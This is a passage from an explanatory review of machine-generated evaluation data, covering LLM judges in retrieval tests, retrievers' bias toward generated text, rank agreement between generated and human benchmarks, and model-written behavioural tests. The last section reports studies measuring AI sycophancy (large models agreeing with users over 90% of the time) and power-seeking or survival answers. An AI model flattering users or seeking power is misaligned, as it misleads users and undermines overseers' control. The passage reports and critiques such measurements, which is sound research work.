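To separate these influences, Rahmani and colleagues fitted a *linear mixed-effects model* to 5,740 scores, a number that matches 35 systems tested on 82 queries with two judges. In outline, the model is

score = baseline + judge + system type + query writer + other features + (judge × each of these) + system's own offset + error

The other features are the query's difficulty and length, the average length of the documents, and the number of models in the system. The system's offset accounts for differences in quality between systems of the same type. The terms with a multiplication sign are *interactions*. For example, the interaction between judge and system type estimates whether GPT-based systems gain more than traditional ones when GPT-4 replaces the human judges.

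The researchers fitted the model to two measures of search quality. MAP (mean average precision) rewards a system for placing relevant passages above irrelevant ones. NDCG also takes into account how relevant each passage is, and gives most credit for the top of the list. These are the estimated extra gains when GPT-4 is the judge, compared with systems that use neither GPT nor T5:

| System uses | Extra gain in MAP | p-value | Extra gain in NDCG | p-value |
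|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +0.032 | 0.006 | +0.018 | 0.254 |
| T5 | −0.001 | 0.927 | +0.008 | 0.688 |
| Both | −0.027 | 0.014 | +0.003 | 0.827 |

If a GPT-based system and a traditional one both scored 0.30 in MAP with human judges, the GPT-based system would be 0.032 ahead with GPT-4 as the judge, everything else equal. The p-value means that if there were no real effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would arise by chance about six times in 1,000.

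The NDCG estimate is smaller and not statistically significant. Systems that use both GPT and T5 did relatively worse in MAP when GPT-4 was the judge, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for GPT-based systems. The published uncertainty may also be too small, because the statistical model assumes that all systems of the same type gain equally from the change of judge.

All of these estimates are about GPT-4 as a judge. The statistical model has no interaction between query writer and system type, so it can't show whether GPT-based systems do better on GPT-4's queries. The plots are therefore the only support for the claim that GPT-4's queries favour those systems. The model does estimate the effect of GPT-4's queries on all systems together. With human judges, scores on those queries were 0.030 higher in MAP and 0.059 higher in NDCG, other things equal.

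Rahmani and colleagues think that such a test is more reliable for comparing systems than for measuring absolute scores. Their estimates of the judge's effect support this. Using GPT-4 instead of people as the judge raised NDCG by an estimated 0.207, while GPT-based systems gained only an extra 0.018, which could change the order only of systems with nearly equal scores. They also caution that their findings come from a single test collection.

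### Search systems that rank generated passages higher

More research has studied generated passages than generated queries. The research on passages mainly concerns *dense retrievers*, search programs that turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and rank passages by how well their numbers match the query's. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024), Dai and colleagues reported that these programs tend to rank a generated passage above a human-written one with the same meaning, which they called *source bias*.

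Their method was to have Llama 2 rewrite each human passage and put both versions in one collection. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the main experiment on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and NQ320K, a set of questions with Wikipedia passages. They scored each retriever twice, first counting only the human versions as correct and then only the generated ones. The measure of bias is

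relative Δ = (human score − generated score) / average of the two × 100%

The formula printed in the paper divides the difference by the sum of the two scores, but the published percentages are calculated by dividing by the average. For example, on SciFact the retriever ANCE scored 15.3 for ranking human passages first and 24.7 for ranking generated ones first. The difference is −9.4 and the average is 20, so relative Δ is −47%. A negative value means generated passages ranked higher.

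| Retriever | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −47.0% | −26.9% |
| BERM | −37.0% | −51.8% |
| TAS-B | −45.3% | −7.1% |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |

These figures are for first place only. Over the top five places, the bias was between −2.4% and −20.5%. Xion and Nejdl copied the BERM results from the original study because its settings were not public.

Retrievers such as ANCE and TAS-B can favour generated passages even though they started out as masked language models. This is evidence against the idea that only causal models favour generated text, and against an early explanation that attributed the preference to similar architectures in retrievers and text generators. The experiments don't rule out a stronger preference in causal models, because they did not include matched causal retrievers.

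Source bias also affects the rank of a passage, which is different from the score of a system. It matters most when human and generated passages compete in one collection. If every passage is generated, a retriever that favours generated text has no human passages to rank lower. The TREC test had generated queries, so its results could differ for reasons unrelated to source bias. According to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), keyword search has varying preferences and is affected less predictably than neural retrievers.

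### The perplexity explanation

Wang and colleagues argue that retrievers rank generated passages higher because those passages have low perplexity. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at different temperatures, and the retriever ANCE gave higher relevance scores to the versions with lower perplexity under BERT. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was below −0.8 on each of three datasets.

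Since rewriting can slightly change a passage's meaning, they also estimated the effect with a two-stage regression. The first stage uses the source of a passage, human or Llama 2, to predict its perplexity. The second measures how relevance scores change with that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, this amounts to a simple division:

effect of perplexity = difference in average relevance score / difference in average perplexity

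As a hypothetical example, if generated passages score 0.5 higher and have a perplexity 10 points lower, the estimate is −0.05 per point of perplexity. For six retrievers on three datasets, 16 of the 18 estimates were negative, and 10 of those were statistically significant.

The calculation assumes that the source affects the relevance score only through perplexity, but rewriting changes other things too. Huang and colleagues note that the generated passages in this kind of dataset are often shorter than the originals. If a retriever scored them higher for being shorter, the calculation would still attribute the whole difference to perplexity. The regression shows that generated passages score higher, which was already known, but it cannot show that perplexity is the reason.

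Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. A retriever built on BERT has learned two tasks, filling in hidden words and matching passages to queries. Under certain conditions, they prove that

slope of retrieval error = K × slope of word-prediction error

where the slopes describe how each error changes with the passage's internal representation, and every entry of K is positive. A change that makes the passage more predictable then also makes it look more relevant. The conditions are strict. For instance, fine-tuning for search must leave the link between BERT's representations and its word predictions intact. The argument is also about filling in hidden words, so it explains why a *masked* model would favour predictable text.

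Their correction for the bias subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each passage's relevance score. To see whether it worked on text from other generators, they repeated the SciFact test with four of them. These are the average biases of the six retrievers before correction, calculated from the published results for the top three places:

| Model that rewrote the passages | Average relative Δ | Retrievers that ranked generated text higher |
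|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −13.6% | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −11.3% | 6 of 6 |
| Mistral | −7.4% | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4 | −4.4% | 5 of 6 |

GPT-4's passages had the smallest advantage, so the larger figures for Llama 2 probably overstate the problem for benchmarks written by GPT-4. But SciFact has only 300 test queries, and the bias with GPT-4's text ranged from −12.0% to +5.0% across retrievers. Five retrievers had ranked GPT-4's text higher before the correction, which was estimated on Llama 2's writing. The correction was too strong for three of them, which then ranked human text higher.

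### Training changes the preference

If source bias came from the type of model, it should stay much the same however the retriever was trained. Xion and Nejdl tested this by measuring retrievers at several stages of training. Contriever gave the clearest results:

| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| Human passages from the same dataset | −16.5% | +96.4% |
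| Llama 2's versions of those passages | −57.1% | −49.7% |

Developers commonly train retrievers on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages labelled as relevant. Contriever ranked human passages higher on both datasets before this training, and generated ones higher afterwards. Its architecture didn't change, so architecture alone can't explain the bias.

Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently pushes retrievers towards generated text, but their other results are less clear. One version of the AugTriever retriever moved the other way on NQ320K, from −95.6% to +7.4%. On SciFact, its score for ranking human passages first fell from 21.7 to 3.0 after training. It had become a poor search system, so its preferences may not be informative.

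They also tested the perplexity explanation more directly. For each query, they checked whether the passage with lower perplexity under the retriever, human or generated, also got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the ranking, this should happen much more than half the time. The rates were close to or below 50%. For Contriever on SciFact, the rate was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% after.

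This is evidence against perplexity as the main cause, but the perplexity estimates may be poor. Retrievers don't predict words, so Xion and Nejdl attached BERT's original word-prediction layer to each one. That layer was trained to work with BERT's representations before retrieval training changed them.

Huang and colleagues studied 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and also found that training affected which passages a retriever favoured. All five retrievers trained on labelled search data favoured generated passages on every dataset, though some differences were not statistically significant. Retrievers without such training had mixed preferences. One of them, SimCSE, favoured human passages on 13 of the 14 datasets. After training on MS MARCO, it favoured generated passages on 13 and showed no preference on the remaining one.

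A proposed explanation is that the training data contain an accidental pattern. Passages labelled as relevant in MS MARCO have lower perplexity and slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. Generated passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to use these features as a sign of relevance will give generated text higher scores, even if its training data contained none.

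To test this, Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers with different *negatives*, the passages that a retriever learns to rank low. In one version, all the negatives were passages labelled as relevant to some other query, so they had the same general style as the correct answers. The average preference for generated text was 0.023, on a scale where 1 means that generated passages fill all of the top five places. It was 0.097 with the standard mix of negatives and 0.109 with only hard negatives from the wider collection. The retrievers with the smallest bias were also less accurate, and the negatives differed in difficulty as well as style, so the researchers call training data a plausible contributor but not the only cause.

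Perplexity seems to have a small effect on relevance scores. Across about 57.6 million query-passage pairs, the two had a correlation of −0.021 to −0.033. If both followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.033 would mean that the more predictable of two passages got the higher score about 51% of the time. That is compatible with the near-chance rates that Xion and Nejdl found. Retrievers may respond to several features of generated text, including perplexity.

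### A direct test with paired models

A direct test of whether GPT-4's text favours causal models would use pairs of models that differ only in whether they are masked or causal, and give them human-written and model-written versions of the same task. Weller and colleagues' models are well suited to this, but their main experiments used existing benchmarks rather than matched versions. In September 2026, Bommarito wrote that the field still needed a matched study of human-written and model-written text.

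SNLI and GPT-4's rewritten version of it would be a good place to start, because both use the same premises and the same three labels. The researchers could train each pair of models on MultiNLI, so that neither model learns the give-away words of either test version directly. They would then test both models on both versions. The results might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Model | Human-written version | Generated version | Gain |
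|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 86% | 90% | 4 points |
| Causal | 83% | 90% | 7 points |

The number of interest is the difference between the gains:

causal advantage = (90 − 83) − (90 − 86) = 3 points

Both models score higher on the generated version, but the causal model gains seven points and the masked model four, and this three-point difference erases the masked model's lead. Comparing the models only on the generated version would show a tie and no sign of bias, while looking only at the causal model would suggest a bias of seven points, even though the masked model gained four of those as well.

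The test would need many pairs. With 6,525 per version, the size of GPT-4's evaluation set, the standard error of the causal advantage would be about 0.8 points if the four scores varied independently, so a three-point advantage would be hard to explain by chance. With 200 pairs per version, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and a three-point advantage could easily arise by chance.

High scores can also create a false advantage. Suppose the masked model goes from 96% to 98% and the causal one from 90% to 95%. The causal model gains three points more, but both models halve their error rates. Researchers should compare error rates as well as percentage points, or choose tasks on which neither model is close to 100%.

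A positive result would not by itself show why causal models gained. Researchers could check whether format matters by presenting each version both as a classification task and as a prompt to continue. If the causal advantage appeared only with prompts, GPT-4's writing would matter only in combination with that format. They could check predictability by selecting human-written items that are as predictable as the generated ones. If causal models gained just as much on those items, predictability would be enough to explain the advantage. Artifacts are another possible cause, since one type of model may be better at using words that give away the answer. If the advantage vanished without those words, that would suggest artifacts were the cause.

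Weller and colleagues give one reason to expect masked and causal models to differ. In sentences about people's jobs, their masked models chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than their causal models did, although both had learned from the same data. The training objective can thus change how a model responds to a text. Their largest models have only 1 billion parameters, so even a clear result from this test might not hold for models the size of GPT-4.

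## Do generated and human-written tests rank systems alike?

People often use a benchmark to choose between systems, and they can still choose the right one when the test is ten points too easy for all of them. *Rank agreement* is how closely two benchmarks match in the order they rank the same systems. To check a generated test, researchers run the same systems on it and on a human-written test of the same skill, then compare the rankings.

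Generated and human-written tests have usually agreed closely when ranking models of widely different ability or some settings of a single system. They have agreed less reliably when ranking systems of similar ability or systems that work in different ways.

### Kendall's tau

Suppose a human-written test ranks five systems A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and a generated test ranks them A, C, B, D, E. Five systems form ten pairs. The tests agree on the order of nine pairs and disagree only about B and C. *Kendall's tau* subtracts the disagreements from the agreements and divides by the number of pairs:

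tau = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a count that *DeepResearch Arena* (2025) uses in its formula for comparing automatic grades with human ones. A Kendall's tau of 1 means that two tests rank the systems in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means that the tests agree on half the pairs. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means that the tests agree on 90% of pairs.

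Two tests can rank a small group of systems alike by chance. With four systems, swapping two adjacent ones lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, and a random order would reach 0.67 or higher one time in six. Tau also gives every pair equal weight, so swapping the top two systems lowers it as much as swapping the bottom two.

Some studies use Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks differently from tau, or Pearson's, which compares the scores themselves. For the five systems above, Spearman's correlation is 0.9. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared over 50 benchmarks and found that Pearson's correlation was generally about 0.2 higher than tau for the same pair. A tau of 0.8 therefore indicates closer agreement than a Spearman's or Pearson's correlation of 0.8.

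### Why the choice of systems matters

If two systems would get 80% and 60% on an endless supply of questions, and their mistakes are independent, the weaker one will score higher on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests of 100 questions. For systems at 71% and 70%, the weaker one will score higher on about two in five, so even two tests written by the same careful people would often rank that pair differently.

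A researcher can get high agreement between benchmarks by choosing systems that are far apart in rank. Perlitz and colleagues found lower agreement among models next to each other in rank than among models picked at random, and the top three models almost never came in the same order on different benchmarks. Tau between two popular chatbot benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models compared. Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing at least ten models, picked at random, and reporting separate results for groups of models close in rank.

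Tests with more questions disagree less by chance. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for data tables that contain text, proves that disagreement between two independent benchmarks of equal size shrinks exponentially as both grow, at a rate that depends on the two models hardest to tell apart. But adding questions cannot remove a systematic difference, such as a generator writing longer questions than real ones.

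Established benchmarks don't agree perfectly either. Perlitz and colleagues compared seven of them on 20 randomly chosen models, and tau ranged from 0.36 to 0.87. MMLU's agreement with the other six was between 0.75 and 0.81. A generated test with a tau of 0.75 against MMLU would agree with it about as well as existing benchmarks do. A generated copy of a specific test should agree more closely with the original, since the seven benchmarks measure partly different skills.

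### Settings of one system

Many company chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer. A search program finds the best-matching passages and a language model uses them to write a reply, an arrangement known as *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). In August 2025, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared human and generated questions as tests of such systems. They used four collections:

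| Dataset | Documents | Human questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 100, with answers of about four words copied from the text |
| ASQA | Wikipedia | 100, deliberately ambiguous, with long answers |
| Launchpad | Manuals for a software product | 94 from real users |
| Sales | A company's sales documents | 99 from real users |

GPT-4o wrote 100 questions with answers for each collection, working from one document at a time, and the researchers did not filter the output. The human-written tests for Launchpad and Sales are partly machine-written, because chatbots drafted the reference answers and people then edited them.

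The first experiment kept GPT-4o mini as the answering model and varied the search. The standard version passed on up to five passages, provided that they matched the question closely enough. The other versions passed on one passage, up to ten, or ten regardless of how well they matched. The researchers ranked these four versions by several measures and averaged tau over the four datasets:

| Measure | What it rewards | Average tau |
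|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences shared with the reference answer | 0.84 |
| ROUGE | Words shared with the reference answer in the same order | 0.67 |
| Semantic similarity | A meaning close to the reference answer | 0.67 |
| Context precision | Relevant passages at the top of the search results | 0.08 |

The agreement is good on the first three measures, but it rests on only four versions. Two perfect matches and two rankings with a single swap would average about 0.84. Much of the ranking was also predictable without testing, because versions with more passages usually did better on both tests.

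On the generated questions, all four versions scored highly on context precision, since the best-matching passage was usually enough to answer them. On most of the human-written sets, the version with one passage did clearly worse. A builder who relied on the generated questions could conclude that one passage is enough, and real users would then get worse answers.

### Different answering models

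In the second experiment, van Elburg and colleagues kept the search settings fixed and changed the model that writes the answers. They compared GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model, which was missing from the Sales test. This time the human and generated questions often ranked the systems differently. Agreement was moderate or strong for some combinations of dataset and measure, but tau was near or below zero for others, and the researchers found no general pattern.

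Their main explanation is *task mismatch*, meaning that the two sets of questions ask for different things. One human question in ASQA is "How many state parks are there in Virginia?", and the answer depends on the year. A generated one asks which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009. Real users' questions were also vaguer than GPT-4o's. SQuAD had the opposite mismatch, since its human questions ask for a short fact and GPT-4o's often ask for an explanation.

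Such a mismatch could affect a comparison of models more than a comparison of search settings, because a vague question has several acceptable answers and models differ in how they handle it. In the first experiment, one model wrote all the answers, so its tendencies were the same in every version.

Two of the measures grade whether an answer is relevant and whether it follows the retrieved passages, without using a reference answer. They gave consistent rankings in the first experiment but not in the second, so differences in the reference answers can't explain all of the disagreement.

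The researchers also suggest that GPT-4o's questions may favour GPT-4o's style of answering, but they did not test this. Chance could be a third cause, since each test had only about 100 questions and some of the models may have been nearly equal. Splitting the human questions into two halves and comparing the rankings would have given a baseline for disagreement due to chance. If the halves disagreed almost as much as the human and generated tests did, task mismatch would explain little of the difference.

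In a post for Pega's *AI Lab* (2026), one of the researchers still recommends supplementing real questions with generated ones, because companies rarely have enough real questions when they start a project.

### Models of widely different ability

Agreement was higher when the generated and human questions were more similar. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) used datasets of passages that people had already written questions about. A generator received the same passages, listed each passage's topics, and wrote a question and answer for each topic. Writing a question from a passage should be easier than answering it without the passage, so a generator might be able to write a usable test even for models stronger than itself.

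They ranked models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough for a laptop, to GPT-4.1. These are the Spearman correlations between the rankings on generated and human questions:

| Generator | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Five generators combined | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
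| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The 0.91 correlation supports Majurski and Matuszek's conclusion that questions grounded in real documents can reproduce a human-based ranking. They also write that their findings are the same for multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but the combined test's correlation drops to 0.61 for open-ended ones. A model judge has to grade open-ended answers, and its grading may add disagreement.

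Even a strong generator could produce a poor test. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so long and detailed that nearly every model scored close to 100%. The Spearman correlation between its test and the human-written one was still 0.75, but the Pearson correlation between scores was only 0.28. Combining several generators protects against a poor one, and in *SILENCER* too, combining them raised the correlation with human-written tests.

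Before the comparison, Llama 4 Maverick also rewrote most of the human questions so that they made sense without the passage, and added wrong options. For example, "What day was the game played on?" became a question about the date of Super Bowl 50 that also named the stadium and its city. This rewriting removes the kind of vagueness that van Elburg and colleagues blame for the disagreements they found. Llama 4 Maverick's role in it may also help explain why the model's own test agreed best on multiple choice, though the researchers tried three models for the rewriting and saw little difference.

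For a harder check, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b to rebuild six subjects of MMLU-Pro from open textbooks. The new questions did not cover the same topics as the originals, yet the Spearman correlation between the system rankings on the two tests was 0.83.

High agreement does not prove that a test measures its intended subject. Majurski and Matuszek also generated tests from a review of robotic prosthetic hands and a paper on benchmark contamination. The two tests' rankings correlated at 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for open-ended questions, although the subjects have little in common. When models differ a lot in general ability, almost any reasonable test will rank them similarly.

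### When the documents are generated too

Majurski and Matuszek's questions came from documents that people had written. In SHELF (September 2026), the library-cataloguing benchmark, language models wrote the documents themselves. Bommarito tested whether its rankings would still match those from human-written text, using passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and LCSHBench, a set of real catalogue records. In the main comparison, 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, had to support sorting the texts into 21 subjects:

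| Pair of datasets | Spearman | 95% interval | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.870 | 0.61 to 0.98 | 0.761 |
| SHELF and LCSHBench | 0.765 | 0.43 to 0.96 | 0.645 |
| Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.958 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.841 |

The 24 models form 276 pairs. Based on tau, SHELF ranks about 33 of these pairs in the opposite order from Gutenberg and about 49 from LCSHBench, while the two human-written datasets differ on about 22. The ranking from SHELF's generated documents is therefore less similar to each human-written dataset's ranking than those two rankings are to each other, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

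Bommarito repeated the comparison with three other tasks: retrieving texts on a subject, grouping texts, and judging whether two texts share a subject. Before running them, he decided that a task would pass if its correlation was at least 0.6 and the interval was above zero. All three passed against both human-written datasets, with correlations from 0.813 to 0.950. The tasks reuse the same documents and labels, so their results are not independent confirmations.

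Words that give away a document's subject do not seem to explain the shortfall. Deleting them from all three datasets slightly lowered SHELF's agreement, from 0.870 to 0.831 with Gutenberg and from 0.765 to 0.748 with LCSHBench.

The scores themselves did not carry over, a risk that Rahmani and colleagues also noted for their search test. A simple word-based classifier trained on SHELF scored 0.88 on other SHELF documents, but 0.41 on LCSHBench and 0.32 on Gutenberg. A classifier trained on Gutenberg also scored only 0.21 on LCSHBench, so machine writing is not the only reason for such drops.

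### Close rivals

SHELF's agreement with LCSHBench depended partly on a few weak models. When Bommarito removed the three that did worst at sorting documents by subject, the correlation on that task fell from 0.765 to 0.655, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. A correlation of 0.655 still passes his threshold, but the interval is compatible with anything from weak to excellent agreement. The twelve best models on SHELF scored within 0.046 of one another, so their exact order may not mean much.

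An early result in the same project shows that testing a narrow group of models can give a misleading correlation. Bommarito compared model rankings on two tasks that used the same SHELF documents, sorting by subject and sorting by genre. The correlation between the rankings was 0.450 for the first nine models, all of them small, and 0.815 for all 24.

There is less evidence about the strongest models. SHELF's ranking covers models with at most 596 million parameters, and Majurski and Matuszek say their method is not yet suitable for frontier models. Those models score close together and get most ordinary questions right, so a few flawed questions can determine their order. A generated version of CondaQA, a reading test about negation, also ranked some models differently from the human-written original.

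### Different kinds of system

Different kinds of system are likely to differ widely in ability, which should make it easier for generated and human-written tests to rank them alike. But a generator's habits may suit one kind better than another. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation*, tested generated search queries with 27 search systems per language: seven keyword systems, 19 dense retrievers and one based on GPT-4o. The queries imitate those of people trying to find something, such as a film, whose name they have forgotten. To write each query, GPT-4o summarised a Wikipedia page and then described its subject without naming it.

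The researchers compared the resulting rankings with rankings from real queries on question-and-answer sites, supplemented with translated English ones where they found too few. They tried eight combinations of prompt, source language and set of pages:

| Language | Kendall's tau | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.61 to 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| Japanese | 0.44 to 0.55 | 0.78 to 0.95 |
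| Korean | 0.58 to 0.74 | 0.80 to 0.97 |

A tau of 0.44 means that the two tests rank 72% of pairs of systems in the same order, and a tau of 0.75 means 87%. The choice of measure can change which prompt looks better. When GPT-4o worked from the full set of Japanese pages, an English prompt gave a tau of 0.55 and a Pearson correlation of 0.89, while a Japanese prompt gave 0.45 and 0.95. Because a few unusually good or bad systems can dominate Pearson's correlation, He and colleagues rely mainly on tau. They also chose the best prompts using the same real queries, so the agreement reported for those prompts is probably somewhat overstated.

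These figures don't show whether the disagreements were between different kinds of system. The seven keyword systems, for example, include versions of the same method with different settings, and some of the swaps may be between systems that perform about equally well.

A direct comparison between two kinds of search comes from a chatbot for students at a Warsaw university. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from the university's web pages and documents. They also surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know, which yielded 322 questions. Of these, 165 had an answer on a fixed page. The scores are the share of questions for which the right page was among the first five results:

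| Search method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, first database | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Dense, second database | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Dense plus keywords, second database | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

Adding keyword search raised the score by 4.7 points on the generated questions, but on the students' questions it brought no gain and made each search slower. These results better support the conclusion that keyword search lost its advantage than that the ranking reversed, as Kucia and Gawlik describe it, because the difference between 0.545 and 0.527 is only three questions out of 165.

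The likely reason is the length of the questions. Keyword search looks for exact words, and the generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions, one of which was just "Timetable?" This is another case of task mismatch, this time in the search component, where van Elburg and colleagues had found good agreement. They had varied how many passages the system used, and more passages can help with both long and short questions. Using generated questions to compare search methods is riskier, because their wording can favour one method.

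The students' questions also have a weakness. A quarter of the 165 concerned the academic calendar, and a program that returned the five most requested pages for every question would score 0.545, as high as the best search method. The same method would score only 0.233 on the generated questions.

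## What goes wrong when models write tests of behaviour?

A generated test of skill can rank systems correctly even when its questions are too easy or oddly worded, because each question still has a right answer. Researchers also test how models behave, such as whether they flatter users, take political positions or say they want power. Many questions in these tests have no right answer. The answer key only marks which option shows the behaviour, and the score is the share of questions on which the model picks that option.

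Biased wording can change which behaviour a question tests, whereas in a mathematics question it changes the difficulty. For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) had a language model write tests of 154 behaviours. One item about the desire for power offers the presidency of the United States, and the answer scored as power-seeking is to accept because the job "would fulfill my altruistic goals for the greater good". A model that chose this answer because it sounds generous would be scored as wanting power.

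The absolute score also matters more in a test of behaviour than in a test of skill, where the ranking of models is often enough. A finding that a model picks the power-seeking answer 88% of the time depends on that figure being accurate, and there is usually no outside reference to check it against.

### How a model wrote tests of 154 behaviours

Anthropic released the study in December 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out, so the internal Anthropic model that wrote the tests predates the GPT-4 class. Before the study, researchers mostly wrote such tests by hand, filled in templates or reused existing data.

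Of the 154 tests, 133 consist of yes/no questions about personality, politics, religion, ethics and goals. To build one, Perez and colleagues put a description such as "subscribes to Christianity" into a fixed prompt, which asked for statements that such a person would agree with and others would not. The generator wrote 5,000 of these and 5,000 that the person would disagree with. The researchers then used a second model to estimate how likely each "agree" or "disagree" label was to be correct. This was a *preference model*, which Anthropic had trained to predict which of two replies people find more helpful. They kept the statements with the most confident labels, up to 500 of each kind, and asked the tested models whether they would say each one. Because half the statements call for "yes" and half for "no", a model that always says "yes" scores 50%.

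To test for flattery, the generator wrote short biographies of people with known views, and the researchers placed these before questions about politics, philosophy and language technology. The largest models agreed with the person described on more than 90% of the philosophy and language technology questions. To test for risks from advanced AI, such as a desire for power or survival, the researchers wrote ten two-option questions by hand for each behaviour and showed the generator five at a time as examples.

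They also expanded Winogender, a human-written test of gender bias, from 60 sentences to about 3,000. Developing the steps to generate and filter the sentences took 40 hours of researchers' time. The test correlates a model's pronoun predictions with the real share of women in each occupation. For all but the smallest model, the correlation on the generated sentences fell within the confidence interval for the original ones. The generated test agreed well with the human-written one, but its sentences had to follow a strict pattern, and official statistics provided a reference.

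### What the crowdworkers agreed on

Three crowdworkers checked each item in a sample from each of the 133 yes/no tests. They rated the items' relevance at 4.4 out of 5 on average, and a majority agreed with the label on 95.5% of them. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement between raters and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.875. Perez and colleagues also had crowdworkers write a version of the questions about advanced AI. Checkers agreed with 93% of the model's labels and 97% of the human writers' labels, and rated the questions' relevance at 4.13 and 4.39 respectively.

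These figures show that people could tell which answer went with the behaviour, but not that the items cover the behaviour evenly, and the workers' comments suggest that many did not. Some complained that items were barely reworded copies of one another. Others noticed that most statements expressed a strong version of the trait, with few in the middle. The filter may have made this worse, since it kept the statements with the clearest labels.

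Extreme statements can hide a model's moderate views. Suppose half the statements in a test of political conservatism are extremely conservative and the other half extremely liberal. A model with moderate views would say "no" to all of them and score 50%, the same as a model that answers at random.

Perez and colleagues also report that the generator sometimes misunderstood the task. Asked for statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would reject, it wrote "I support slavery", which nearly everyone would reject. It also wrote worse items when the prompt described "an AI system" instead of "a person", and when the concept was unusual. The researchers warn against taking a tested model's answers at face value, since it may state a desire only because such statements are common in its training text.

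Anthropic trained the generator, the filter and the tested models in similar ways, so the study can't show whether another company's generator would have led to the same scores.

### Human and model questions about the same behaviour

If people and a model write questions about the same behaviour, a tested model should get similar scores on both sets. Dev and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, using the roughly 24,500 questions about advanced AI. These questions cover 16 categories, and people wrote about a third of them.

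The average gap between the two sets was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Dev and colleagues report statistically significant differences in 14 of the 16 categories, though an appendix implies 15. Their tests compare four runs on the same questions, so they can rule out randomness in the models' answers as the cause, but not randomness in the choice of questions.

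The 88% is especially uncertain because the audit also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted. If that score came from an uncorrected key, the real figure would be 12%. The gap would then be 13 points instead of 63, and the model-written questions would make Haiku look less power-seeking than the human-written ones. The keys were probably inverted after the crowdworkers checked the labels, because the workers' agreement with the labels averaged 93%, and it could have averaged at most 87.5% if two of the 16 keys had already been inverted.

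The two sets also differ in format. The human-written questions have a consistent layout, end with "Answer:" and offer up to eight options. The model-written ones have irregular headings, no such ending and always two options. A model that guesses would therefore match the behaviour half the time on the model-written questions, but less often on human-written ones with more options. Some model-written options include notes such as "(CORRECT)" or "(DON'T PICK THIS)", which Dev and colleagues think the generator reproduced from its training data. Some questions appear more than ten times.

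To compare the content, the researchers ran every question through an embedding model. Using these embeddings, a simple classifier could tell the two sets apart with 99% accuracy, although the researchers found it hard to do so when reading random examples. A language model that compared samples suggested that the sets differed in formality, readability, realism and topic.

Dev and colleagues then had newer models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, write the questions again. The gap in scores fell to 2 or 3 points and the classifier's accuracy to 70%, but only after they extracted common topics from the human-written questions and told the generator to cover them. At least part of the original gap therefore arose because the model-written questions covered different topics from the human-written ones. The researchers left the extracted topics out of their final version because they did not want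 to treat the human-written questions as the standard.

They had some reason for this, since GPT-4o mini rated the quality of the human-written questions at 7.2 out of 10 and the original model-written ones at 8.1. The rating instructions reserve scores of 8 and above for questions about what a model would do in a realistic situation, rather than what it says it prefers. A model judge may also favour model-written text, so the ratings are weak evidence that the human questions were worse.

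The audit checks tests of behaviour with a useful method that Dev and colleagues call *limit testing*. They told GPT-4o mini to answer in the most power-seeking way possible, and then in the least power-seeking way. If a question gets the same answer both times, it can't measure a tendency to seek power. The new questions allowed a wider range of scores in most categories, but the range stayed narrow for questions about self-awareness, where the contrasting answer often required the model to pretend to be human, for instance by saying it loves spicy food.

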